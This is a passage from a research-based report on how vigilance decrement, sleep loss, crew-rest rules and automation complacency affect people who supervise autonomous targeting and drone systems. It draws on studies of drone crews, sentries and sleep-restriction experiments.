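| Less able to tell faulty from sound | 70% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| Unchanged, but looks away a fifth of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.64 |

The reluctant supervisor and the less able one catch the same share of faults and differ only in how often they raise false alarms. A better image would help the less able supervisor more than the reluctant one, who needs a reason to object more often. The supervisor who looks away is harder to diagnose, because her figures look like a mixture of lost sensitivity and reluctance even though she judges what she does look at as well as before.

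Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these changes occurs. A stricter criterion is the most consistent finding, while the evidence for lost sensitivity is more mixed. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had listeners detect either a tone hidden in noise or a slight increase in a repeated tone's loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the loudness task, in which listeners had to compare each tone with one they remembered, and only when sounds came 30 times a minute rather than 15. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, including many with slower and simpler tasks.

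Some of that decline may be an artefact. If a watcher wrongly objects to one sound case in 500 during the first half-hour and to none in the second, her measured false alarms cannot fall any further. If she then becomes even more reluctant to object, only her hits fall, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. David Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in words for creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell.

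Other psychologists have disputed Thomson's argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far if it means sensitivity never declines. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people did not respond at all. A year later, another team applied the same method to a large earlier experiment and found lapses where sensitivity had seemed to fall. It is well established that people become more reluctant to report a signal as a watch goes on, and lapses probably explain part of what earlier researchers took for lost sensitivity. But Parasuraman's result suggests a simple precaution. Someone who checks whether a building has changed should have the old satellite image next to the new one, so she doesn't have to rely on memory.

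### Why people miss rare faults

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the others. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. When targets were more common, people were more likely to report one, whether or not it was there. Over time, participants became less willing to report a target, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets held steady. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching images that resembled scanned baggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

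Part of this reluctance is rational. If p is the share of proposals that are faulty, and a missed fault is R times as bad as a needless objection, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/(p × R)] / d′

Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 2.7 and one proposal in a hundred is faulty. If she considers missing a fault and objecting to a sound proposal equally bad, her best criterion is 1.7, and she will catch only about 36% of the faults. If she considers a missed fault a hundred times worse, her best criterion is about zero. She will then catch 91% of the faults but also object to 9% of the sound proposals, or nearly two an hour on the night shift with 20 proposals an hour. A commander who reprimands her for each of those objections is in effect telling her to return to the higher criterion, at which she misses most of the faults.

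Even a supervisor who is cautious at first will learn that faults are rare. In 1978, Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and concluded that people initially overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the real rate. He considered this adjustment a major reason for the decline in detection. It also carries over between sessions. People who train with frequent signals do better in later tests, whether signals are then frequent or rare.

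A manager who tracks only the share of a supervisor's objections that are justified can easily mistake growing reluctance to object for growing skill. Among 1,000 proposals of which ten are faulty, the fresh supervisor in the table raises about 58 objections, of which 8.5 on average are justified. The reluctant one raises about 27, of which seven are justified. The justified share rises from 15% to 26%, even though the reluctant supervisor catches fewer faulty proposals.

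### Drone operators and drivers

In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 soldiers watch a map on a tablet in an Army drone simulator. The soldiers pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. Each soldier worked for two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19 a minute, in varying order, with a 15-minute break in between. All had slept at least six hours the night before and had gone without caffeine.

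At four events a minute, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes and 88% in the next 15, then roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. At 19 events a minute, it averaged 91%, with no significant decline. Average reaction time rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15-minute period to 1.28 seconds in the third, then levelled off.

On a second day, some soldiers also steered the drone's camera by hand to keep it on a target. Others had five minutes of bright blue-green light from a visor-mounted device before they started, and again during the break. Neither measure clearly helped. The pandemic cut the study short, leaving two groups of five and one of ten, so a useful effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

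The percentages also make the main result look more secure than it is. An analysis of both workloads together found no significant change in accuracy. The decline at four events a minute was only just significant when Kelley and colleagues analysed that condition separately. On the second day, accuracy fell at 19 events a minute as well. The decline is still credible in general because it closely matches decades of other results, but a designer should not rely on the faster pace to keep people accurate.

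The soldiers were not drone operators, and even the slow condition was busier than many real posts. Its four events a minute add up to 240 an hour, twelve times the night-shift supervisor's 20 proposals. Kelley and colleagues suspect that real events are often rarer than those in their study.

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar task if the car steers itself and they must watch for hazards it might not recognise. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants did this in a simulator for 40 minutes. Their detection of hazards "declined precipitously", their reactions slowed, and they rated the drive as demanding and stressful. Fear of a real crash might keep some drivers more attentive than they would be in a simulator. But hazards are far rarer on a real motorway than in an experiment, which should make each one easier to miss.

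### Rival explanations

Psychologists do not agree on why the decrement happens, and the main explanations lead to different advice about breaks and workload.

The most popular explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. If so, rest should help, and performance should decline sooner when the work is more demanding. Detection does tend to fall faster when there are more routine events to inspect. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people also rate the workload of watching higher than that of mental arithmetic, and in one experiment their reported fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes. But very short breaks seem to help more than the theory predicts. In 1958, Herbert Jenkins gave some participants a 30-second pause every five minutes and found that their detections and reaction times held up much better. It isn't obvious how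 half a minute could restore what five minutes of work had used up. The theory could accommodate this by assuming faster recovery, but that flexibility is a weakness. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises it as "at best a qualitative and vague model".

Another explanation is underload, meaning that the work is so monotonous that people respond automatically or think about something else. If so, any interruption should help, even one that offers no rest, and so should extra work. Mackworth's telephone call and the soldiers' first day in the drone simulator both fit this explanation. Most events in that simulator apparently required a key press, so the faster pace kept the soldiers active, whereas a faster stream of routine events in a classic experiment only adds things to ignore. But underload does not easily explain why performance also declines on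 complex tasks, and extra mental demands seem to help only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decrement returns. Thomson has proposed a compromise in which people keep the same mental resources throughout but gradually lose control over where they direct them, so more of those resources go to daydreaming.

If the decline comes mainly from the watcher's expectations, a break should do little unless it changes them. More frequent faults should help, as should feedback about missed ones. The work on rare targets and the benefit of feedback in Mackworth's experiments both support this explanation. His danger zone result counts against it, because participants told to expect more signals did no better. They may not have believed the warning, or people may learn how common signals are only by seeing them.

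Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will cover all the findings. They expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. Frequent short breaks are the safer choice for a designer, because two of the three explanations predict a benefit and Jenkins found that breaks helped. Giving a bored supervisor more work is riskier, because it could make her more alert or tire her. The theories don't establish how much extra work is too much, so someone would have to test it at the actual post.

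### How far the results carry over to real work

Some psychologists have long suspected that the decrement is partly a product of the laboratory. Real watchers know their system, have colleagues around them and usually do more than stare at one display. In the early 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor complex displays with six to 36 signal sources. The decrement was small or absent, even over several hours, though participants still missed signals throughout. Early studies with simulated air-traffic radar gave similar results when few aircraft were on the screen, but with 16 aircraft, people took longer to notice changes as a two-hour session went on.

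Studies of nuclear control rooms describe experienced operators who use their knowledge of the plant and its procedures to compensate for lapses in attention. This is encouraging for posts where people understand the system well and actively look for trouble, but less so for a supervisor who sees only a stream of finished proposals.

Sentry duty is closer to the laboratory task. In a 1989 study, soldiers spent three hours in a simulated foxhole, watching for silhouettes of enemy troops and firing a rifle simulator at them. The soldiers took longer to detect the targets as time passed, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

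*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is impossible. It points out that attention pulses several times a second, that the brain networks behind it fluctuate, and that lifeguards get markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience. It acknowledges that some people, such as elite soldiers and Buddhist monks, seem to be exceptions because they hold their attention for unusually long periods, but argues that even they lapse when researchers measure them closely.

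To set the length of a watch, an organisation needs to know how many faults a supervisor will miss after an hour. Probably nobody can be perfectly vigilant, but proving that a supervisor will miss some faults is little help in setting the length. A split-second lapse in attention may hide a brief blip on a radar screen, but it will not hide an ambulance from someone who studies an image for two minutes.

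In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review, also led by Sharpe, that found performance declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding tasks. They overstate the result when they say the effects were often so large that time on task alone explained most of the variation in performance. The statistic they cite, partial eta squared, leaves out the variation that other factors explain, which in studies like these typically includes lasting differences between people. It can therefore be high even when the decline is small in absolute terms, provided that nearly everyone declines by a similar amount.

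Sharpe and colleagues concede that nobody has proved a hard biological limit, and that laboratory results do not always transfer to real work. Their most useful observation is that no agreed standards based on this research exist for how long a person may monitor something without a break. They also consider passive monitoring of automation perhaps the worst possible job for human attention. The evidence supports them best where signals are rare and the watcher has nothing else to do, as in many on-the-loop posts.

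A supervisor in the loop has a somewhat different task. Each proposal stays on her screen until she deals with it, so she is unlikely to overlook its arrival. In 1971, Donald Broadbent concluded from the research then available that detection does not decline when signals remain visible. But a fault inside a proposal is harder to notice than a lamp that stays lit. If she gets worse at finding such faults, it is more likely because she is looking less carefully or has grown reluctant to object. Mackworth's curve does not show how quickly either would happen at 20 proposals an hour, and there seems to be little direct research on this.

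### Choosing the length of a watch

For passive watching, how quickly accuracy falls matters more than its exact level. If the soldiers' accuracy at four events a minute is typical, a 30-minute watch averages 90%, a one-hour watch 85% and a two-hour watch about 83%. If accuracy then stayed at 80%, a four-hour watch would average 81%. Cutting watches from four hours to two would therefore raise average accuracy by less than two percentage points, while cutting them from two hours to 30 minutes would raise it by more than seven. Halving a long watch will probably not make supervisors much sharper unless it also gives them more sleep.

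This calculation assumes that each supervisor returns fully recovered. Mackworth's participants did so after a half-hour rest, but his experiment does not show that people could repeat the cycle all night. Half an hour on and half an hour off would also take twice as many people, and supervisors could lose track of what is happening at each change of watch. For a post with rare, brief signals and serious consequences, 20 to 30 minutes is still a reasonable first choice. The evidence does not justify so short a watch where proposals stay on the screen and each one requires real work. A designer could start with an hour or two there and measure the results.

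Quiet time on watch does not replace rest. In a 1975 experiment, people who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who worked at the fast pace throughout. A supervisor who has watched an empty screen for an hour may therefore do badly in the first minutes of an attack, when she is most needed. If the commander knows roughly when the attack will begin, it makes sense to change the watch shortly beforehand and let the new supervisor practise at the expected tempo.

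A post's ordinary log is not enough to show whether its watches are too long. At 20 proposals an hour, one in a hundred of them faulty, a supervisor meets a real fault about once every five hours. Meeting a hundred would take some 500 hours on duty, and in most cases nobody would learn of the ones she missed. To draw a curve for her post, an evaluator has to plant faults and record both hits and false alarms for each quarter of an hour. The curve will hold only for people in a similar state. The soldiers in the drone simulator had slept beforehand and worked for about four hours, so their results cannot be assumed to hold for the eleventh hour of a night shift.

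## Limit duty hours and protect sleep

By the eleventh hour of a night shift, a supervisor has usually been awake for much longer than eleven hours, and she is working against her body clock. Breaks during the watch may ease the vigilance decrement, but they do little about either problem. She needs sleep, and her commander largely decides how much she can get.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

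Two processes account for most of the change in a person's alertness over a day. Sleep pressure grows while she is awake and falls while she sleeps. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps aligned with day and night. It raises alertness by day and lowers it at night, however well she has slept.

Sleep pressure grows through an ordinary day, but the body clock's push towards wakefulness also strengthens until the evening. The two nearly cancel out, so people can feel as fresh at 8 p.m. as at 2 p.m. Around bedtime the clock's push weakens. People who stay up soon become sleepy and are usually at their worst between about 3 and 6 a.m. Later in the morning they may feel better without having slept, because the clock's push is strengthening again.

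Sleep researchers have separated the two processes by putting volunteers on a "day" of almost 43 hours, with about 33 hours awake and ten in bed. The body clock cannot adjust to such a long day, so the volunteers are awake at every phase of the clock. They also get the equivalent of less than six hours in bed per 24 hours. In one three-week experiment of this kind, volunteers reacted almost normally for the first hours after each long sleep. But as the weeks passed, each additional hour awake slowed their reactions more, especially during the body's night. A supervisor who has slept too little for weeks might therefore pass a test at the start of her watch and do badly at the end.

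### From a sleep history to a prediction

Air forces and airlines use software that combines the two processes to predict how tired a roster will make people. One widely used model is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues published in 2004. It treats sleep as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full and loses 30 units for every hour awake, so it would run dry after four days without sleep. It refills during sleep, faster when it is emptier and when the body clock favours sleep. If R is the number of units left, then

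predicted performance (%) = 100 × R/2,880 + clock effect − grogginess after waking

For a well-rested person, the clock effect ranges from about +9 points at 8 p.m. to −9 at 4 a.m., and it grows slightly as the reservoir empties. Grogginess lowers the score by up to five points and wears off within about two hours. The score is roughly a person's speed on simple mental tests as a percentage of her rested best, so a score of 64% does not mean she will catch 64% of faults.

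Suppose a supervisor who normally sleeps eight hours spends five nights sleeping only from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. With constants close to those of the published model, her shortfall when she wakes is

0.45 × shortfall at bedtime − 124 units

On the first night she goes to bed after 19 hours awake, so she is 570 units short. She wakes up 133 units short, loses another 570 during the day and goes to bed 703 units short. Repeating the calculation gives these predictions:

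| | Reservoir at waking | 2 p.m. | 10 p.m. | 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the short nights | 100% | 93% | 92% | 73% |
| After one | 95% | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| After two | 93% | 87% | 85% | 66% |
| After three | 92% | 86% | 84% | 65% |
| After four | 92% | 85% | 84% | 64% |
| After five | 92% | 85% | 84% | 64% |

Five short nights lower her predicted score at 2 p.m. by about eight points. Her score falls by about 20 points in a single evening if she stays on duty from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., because her body clock reduces her alertness while her sleep reservoir drains. FAST, a scheduling program built on SAFTE, sets a warning line at 77.5%. Scores below it correspond to a person who has lost a whole night's sleep, according to *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008). On these predictions, the supervisor stays above the line all week if her duty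 ends at 10 p.m., but at 2 a.m. she is below it even before the short nights begin.

### Experiments with short nights

In the table, most of the decline comes in the first two nights, because an emptier reservoir refills faster. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether real people level off in this way.

The two best-known experiments appeared in 2003 and used the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), in which a person presses a button as soon as a counter starts on a display. The counter starts at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds for ten minutes, and any response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

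*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, reports on 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without sleep. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, lapses of attention kept increasing throughout the two weeks. By the end, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two. The abstract combines these results in the statement that six hours "or less" produced deficits equal to up to two lost nights, which makes six hours look worse than it was.

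The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less than their lapses did, so they were largely unaware of how far their performance had declined. A supervisor whose commander asks whether she is fit to continue may therefore sincerely say yes when she is not.

Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, gave 66 volunteers with commercial driving licences three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for seven nights, then eight hours for three nights. The three-hour group lapsed more often as the week went on. The five-hour group, who slept 4.7 hours on average, were significantly slower from the third day and lapsed more from the sixth, but their speed seemed to settle at a lower level. The seven-hour group slowed a little without lapsing more, and the nine-hour group held steady.

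Belenky and colleagues concluded that the brain adapts to moderate sleep loss by stabilising performance at a reduced level. The table above fits that conclusion, but Van Dongen's results do not. The Sleep Research Society's *Why We Need Sleep* (2024) also conflicts with it, describing attention failures that build up steadily over five nights of six hours' sleep. A week may be too short to distinguish a plateau from a slow decline.

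The disagreement matters a great deal to a planner who relies on a single model, because another reading of the evidence is far more pessimistic. Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses depended on the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. The supervisor in the example is awake for 19 hours a day, so after five short nights her excess is nearly 16 hours. On that measure she is about as impaired as someone who has been awake for 32 hours without a break. The reservoir model, by contrast, predicts 85% for her at 2 p.m. on the fifth day, but only about 68% for someone who has been up since the previous morning.

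Recovery also seems to be slower than the simple model predicts. In the model, two nights of eight hours' sleep refill the reservoir to more than 99%. In an earlier experiment, people who had slept four to five hours a night for a week seemed to need two full nights to recover. But Belenky and colleagues found that after three nights of eight hours in bed, the five-hour group was still slower than at the start. Newer fatigue models add a second, slower process to account for this. A single day off after a hard week is probably not enough.

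Averages also hide large differences in how sleep loss affects people. In *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004) repeatedly deprived the same volunteers of sleep and found that those who did badly once tended to do badly again. The people who felt sleepiest were not necessarily those whose performance suffered most. A commander could in principle test who copes best with night duty, but giving those people all the night watches would soon wear them out too.

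### Which abilities fail first

In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol. They had 40 people do a computerised test of hand-eye coordination every half-hour, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, participants did as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, their performance matched a level of about 0.10%.

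*Understanding and Enhancing Crew Endurance* (Moundalexis, McKneely and colleagues, 2011) equates 18 to 20 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal driving limit in most American states. Interpolating between Dawson and Reid's two figures gives about 21 hours. The exact number matters little, because the comparison covers only one kind of task and doesn't separate the effect of long wakefulness from that of the time of day. Dawson and Reid's participants reached 17 hours awake late at night, which accounts for part of their decline. The comparison is still useful because people tend to underrate the danger of fatigue, whereas no commander would let a supervisor approve strikes after several drinks.

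Sleep loss affects some abilities more than others. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation and found the largest effect on lapses in simple attention. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small and could have been due to chance. A tired supervisor may therefore still be able to explain the rules of engagement and work through a familiar problem. She is more likely to fail by not noticing a problem, which is particularly dangerous because her job is to watch for them.

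Sleep loss can impair a supervisor's judgement even if she stays alert. Moundalexis and colleagues report that it harms people's ability to understand and adapt to quickly changing circumstances. They also cite an experiment by William Killgore and colleagues in which people who had not slept made riskier choices on the Iowa Gambling Task, where players must learn from wins and losses which decks of cards are bad in the long run. A supervisor whose intelligence picture changes during the night has to revise what she believed at the start of it. This is more like the gambling task than a reasoning test, which usually presents a clear problem with all the information needed to solve it.

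In a study that R. P. Larsen published in 2001, Norwegian military cadets who had slept very little during a gruelling exercise were ordered to fire at targets that turned out to be live people. Many of the cadets pulled the trigger. The organisers had made the weapons harmless. The exercise combined sleep loss with severe stress and strong pressure to obey, so it cannot show how much tiredness contributed. In battle, a person who is supposed to be able to refuse an order or a proposal has to notice that something is wrong under the same three conditions.

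### Predator crews on shift work

Some of the best field evidence comes from crews of the Predator, an armed American drone, who flew missions over Iraq and Afghanistan from ground control stations at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. A Pentagon planning document had presented this distance as an advantage because crews could take turns while the aircraft stayed in the air. But the squadron had been operating around the clock at surge level for more than 1,000 days.

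In spring 2005, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) tested 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff there for *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*. The crews worked 8.5-hour shifts. Pilots changed between day, evening and night shifts every one or two weeks, and sensor operators every three months. After a shift, average reaction time on the PVT was 10.9% longer than before, and the slowest tenth of responses were 17.8% slower. Average reaction time increased most on the night shift. Accuracy on a mental arithmetic test stayed about the same, but the number of correct answers per minute fell by 5.1%.

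Lapses did not increase significantly between the start and the end of a shift. This is somewhat reassuring, because the slowdown may be too small to matter to a supervisor with two minutes per case. But the study had only 28 people, so it could easily have missed a real increase. In the simulator flying test, pilots held their airspeed much less accurately after a shift but controlled altitude slightly better, perhaps because they had practised.

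On a questionnaire, 15 of the 28 participants (54%) met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, a condition in which work hours clash with the body clock and cause insomnia or excessive sleepiness. Among 44 crew members of AWACS radar aircraft, who also had a demanding schedule, only three (7%) met the criteria. A questionnaire can't establish a diagnosis, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

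The crews' logs and wrist sensors both showed an average of about seven hours of sleep a day, which does not seem especially short. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the sleep was of poor quality, and calculate that it was equivalent to only 4.4 to 5.6 hours. That estimate depends on an arbitrary scale that counts an hour of "moderate" sleep as 40 minutes, so it is a poor measure of how much sleep the crews really lost. Poor sleep quality is still plausible, because people who sleep by day against their body clock tend to sleep more lightly.

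The squadron then changed its schedule. Pilots had been working five days, taking one off, working five more and taking three off, and they changed shifts weekly. Under the new schedule, everyone worked six days, took three off and changed shifts monthly. In December 2006, Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators and found fatigue essentially unchanged. Respondents slept an average of 6.4 hours a day. About 40% reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the control station during a boring period, while operating an armed aircraft. Tired people may have been more willing to fill in an online survey about fatigue, but that is unlikely to fully explain these results.

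The new schedule gave pilots three days off in every nine instead of four in every 14, which adds only about 17 days off a year. When Tvaryanas and colleagues ran four possible schedules through FAST, none did better than the new one. SAFTE, the model behind FAST, does not account for light. They warn that it therefore probably overestimates how well people perform on permanent night shifts, because morning sunlight on the way home keeps pulling the body clock back towards daytime.

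They concluded that the main problem was a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the Air Force required 12. Rearranging the same shifts could not give crews the rest they needed. Commanders should therefore be wary of treating a new roster as a cheap substitute for staff, although comparisons of naval watch schedules show that the pattern of hours can matter.

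The problem extended beyond one squadron. Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011) later surveyed 426 operators of the Predator and the larger Reaper for *Facets of Occupational Burnout*. They found high emotional exhaustion in 26% of active-duty operators and 14% of those in the National Guard and reserves. About half of each group attributed a moderate to large part of their stress to shift work, and operators generally blamed working conditions more than the combat they saw.

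Few studies seem to test drone crews before and after a shift, so designers still rely heavily on results that are two decades old. Software has since taken over more of the flying, which may reduce the physical work but leaves more monitoring. Two-thirds of the participants in 2005 already described their work as at least moderately boring.

### What crew-rest rules guarantee

Aviation and nuclear power have regulated working hours for decades, and their rules are the obvious models for supervisors of autonomous systems. In *Military Readiness* (2024), the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists many of the military's rules. The table compares three of them with Part 117, which has applied to American airline pilots since 2014, and with the rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2008 for key staff at power plants.

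| People covered | Limit on duty | Rest between duties | Longer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crews with two pilots | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | 60 duty hours a week; 30 hours off in a row each week |
| Air Force aircrew | Varies by aircraft | Typically 12 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | Caps on flying hours, including over 30 and 90 days |
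| Army air traffic controllers | 8 hours as standard, 10 at most | 8 hours | Normally 40 hours a week; 24 hours off in a row each week |
| Navy surface crews | None in the sleep rule | A chance to sleep for 7.5 hours a day, in one or two periods | None in the sleep rule |
| Key staff at nuclear plants | 16 hours in any 24, and 26 in any 48 | 10 hours, or 8 during some changes of shift | 72 hours in any 7 days; 34 hours off in a row in any 9 days |

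The airline rule is the best model for a watch floor, because it allows less duty at hours when the body clock lowers alertness. A pilot who reports between midnight and 4 a.m. may work for only nine hours, whereas one who reports in the morning may work for up to 14. The nuclear limits are the same at any hour, so they permit a 16-hour stretch that ends at 5 a.m., when the worker may well have been awake for 18 hours.

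Staying within caps on flying time is not evidence that shift workers are rested. Every pilot and sensor operator in the 2005 Predator study was within the Air Force's limits, and those who were more fatigued had not flown more hours over the previous 30, 60 or 90 days. Thompson and colleagues concluded that such limits had serious shortcomings as a safeguard against fatigue, because an hour at 4 a.m. counts the same as an hour at noon. The study was small and everyone in it was below the caps, so it could not show what would happen without any limit.

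Rest rules may not do much better on their own. Thompson and Tvaryanas (2006), in *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations*, questioned 172 people and found that aircrew, who had detailed work and rest rules, were as tired as maintenance staff. The rules may have been useless, or they may have kept aircrew from being more tired than maintenance staff, and a survey cannot establish which.

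A more basic limitation of the rules is that they guarantee only an opportunity to sleep. In Belenky and colleagues' quiet laboratory, nine hours in bed at night produced 7.9 hours of sleep and seven hours produced 6.3, so eight hours would presumably produce about seven. A supervisor who comes home at 8 a.m. to daylight, traffic noise and children will often sleep less. Even a 12-hour break becomes tight once she has travelled both ways, eaten and dealt with urgent tasks.

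Even a perfect day's sleep would not guarantee that she was alert on watch. Suppose she is on duty from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. If she got up at 7 a.m. on the day her shift began, the reservoir model predicts 67% at 5 a.m. If she instead slept so well during the day that she woke at 5 p.m. with a full reservoir, it still predicts only 78%, barely above FAST's warning line. A little over half of the remaining loss comes from the 12 hours she has been awake by then and the rest from the body clock, and a rule about time off changes neither.

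Part 117 also requires pilots to report for duty rested and forbids an airline to let a pilot fly if she says she is too tired. This is worth copying because it gives her a recognised way to refuse. But people who have slept badly for two weeks tend not to notice how impaired they are, and a supervisor may fear the consequences of speaking up. An Air Force inspection found that 12% of more than 8,000 shift workers had experienced a harmful event related to fatigue, but only 31% of those affected had reported it.

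### How much soldiers actually sleep

Under Pentagon policy, the services are to include at least seven hours of sleep per 24-hour period in their duty schedules and battle plans, but only "as mission requirements permit". Pentagon surveys from 2005 to 2018 consistently found that most service members slept six hours or less. GAO also surveyed people in jobs with a high risk of fatigue, such as pilots, drone operators and nuclear missile crews. Of the 190 officers whose answers it analysed, 26% slept less than six hours and half described their sleep as poor. Only about 14% of those contacted replied, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole force, but they are consistent with the much larger Pentagon surveys.

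Comments from the survey show that people can obey a rest rule and still be exhausted. A Marine fighter pilot explained that the rules covered only the night before a flight. Other days were effectively unregulated, so pilots gave up sleep on those days to catch up on paperwork the rules had kept them from doing. A supervisor's rest therefore needs protection from other duties throughout the week, not just before a watch.

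GAO made nine recommendations, mostly about who should be in charge of managing fatigue. By August 2026 it listed seven as implemented. Each service had named an office responsible for fatigue, and in February 2026 the Pentagon formally designated a working group to oversee the subject. The two still open call for a complete list of fatigue research and for using that list to reduce duplication. The auditors had counted nearly 130 projects between 2017 and 2023, including 48 that studied wearable devices, many of them the same model.

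This is administrative progress, and somebody is now accountable for the problem. But none of the nine recommendations sets a minimum amount of sleep or a maximum number of hours awake, so closing them does not show that anyone sleeps longer.

### Planning duty around sleep

Commanders should count supervisors' hours from when they wake up, because a limit on duty hours alone ignores the time they were awake beforehand. Van Dongen's estimate of 15.8 hours suggests that nobody should have been awake for more than about 16 hours by the end of a watch. A supervisor who gets up at 7 a.m. should hand over by 11 p.m. If she has to work until 6 a.m., she needs a substantial sleep in the afternoon or evening, and her employer needs to provide time and a dark, quiet room for it.

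Night watches should also be shorter than day watches. In a 1998 study of Army drone operators, target detection and reaction times got worse at night when flights lasted eight to ten hours, but not when they lasted three. The study was small, and three hours is not a proven limit, but the result suggests that a short watch can protect performance even when the body clock is at its low point, provided the supervisor has slept beforehand.

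During a long campaign, the roster should include recovery time before people ask for it. Two full nights of sleep is a reasonable minimum after a week of short sleep, and Belenky's results suggest that even three may not be enough. Wrist sensors can show whether people sleep in the time set aside for it, but commanders will get accurate data only if a bad night leads to relief from duty rather than punishment.

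Short naps on duty can help. In the 2006 Predator survey, people who napped at work were more likely to be dangerously sleepy, but Tvaryanas and colleagues reasonably assume that they napped because they were tired. Someone else has to cover the post during a nap, and a supervisor who has just woken up needs time before she makes decisions, since grogginess can last an hour or more. Tvaryanas and colleagues also recommended bright light in the control station to help crews on a long run of night shifts adjust their body clocks.

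Stimulants are a stopgap for when relief does not arrive. The U.S. military permits caffeine, modafinil and dextroamphetamine under certain conditions, as well as drugs that help people sleep before a mission. Moundalexis and colleagues warn of dependency and of side effects such as dizziness and an irregular heartbeat, and advise against using drugs in place of a good schedule. A drug may also restore some abilities and not others. In 2007, Killgore and colleagues gave caffeine to people who had been awake for 75 hours, and it did not stop them from making risky choices on the gambling task, although caffeine is known to speed up reactions. A supervisor on stimulants might therefore respond promptly to every proposal while her judgement is still impaired, and anyone who checks only her reaction times would think she was fit.

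## Allow for over-reliance on a machine that is usually right

Even a rested supervisor with two minutes for every proposal may stop checking, because the machine is right so often that checking seems like wasted effort and nearly always would be. A second supervisor may stop for the same reason.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking too little because a machine is usually right. Automation bias means following a machine's advice against other available evidence. A supervisor who approves a strike without opening the latest satellite image is complacent. If she opens it, sees what looks like a playground, and approves the strike anyway because the software has labelled the building a barracks, she shows automation bias. A rule that blocks approval until she has opened the image might reduce complacency, but it would not stop her from trusting the label over what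 she sees in the image.

People also rely on a machine when they take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. If, as Bloomberg's sources said, staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the school in Minab, getting no warning would have reassured them as much as a false "all clear".

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that experts are susceptible as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and in their view neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That is discouraging, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on overseers staying aware of their own bias. Training might still reduce the bias, though, and the Patriot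 case below gives some reason to think that bad training makes it worse.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why better machines can make the supervisor's job harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. These people get out of practice because the machine normally does the work, yet they must step in when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer's decisions. If the designer chose a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the person has no time to repeat the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

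### Parasuraman's experiment with four gauges

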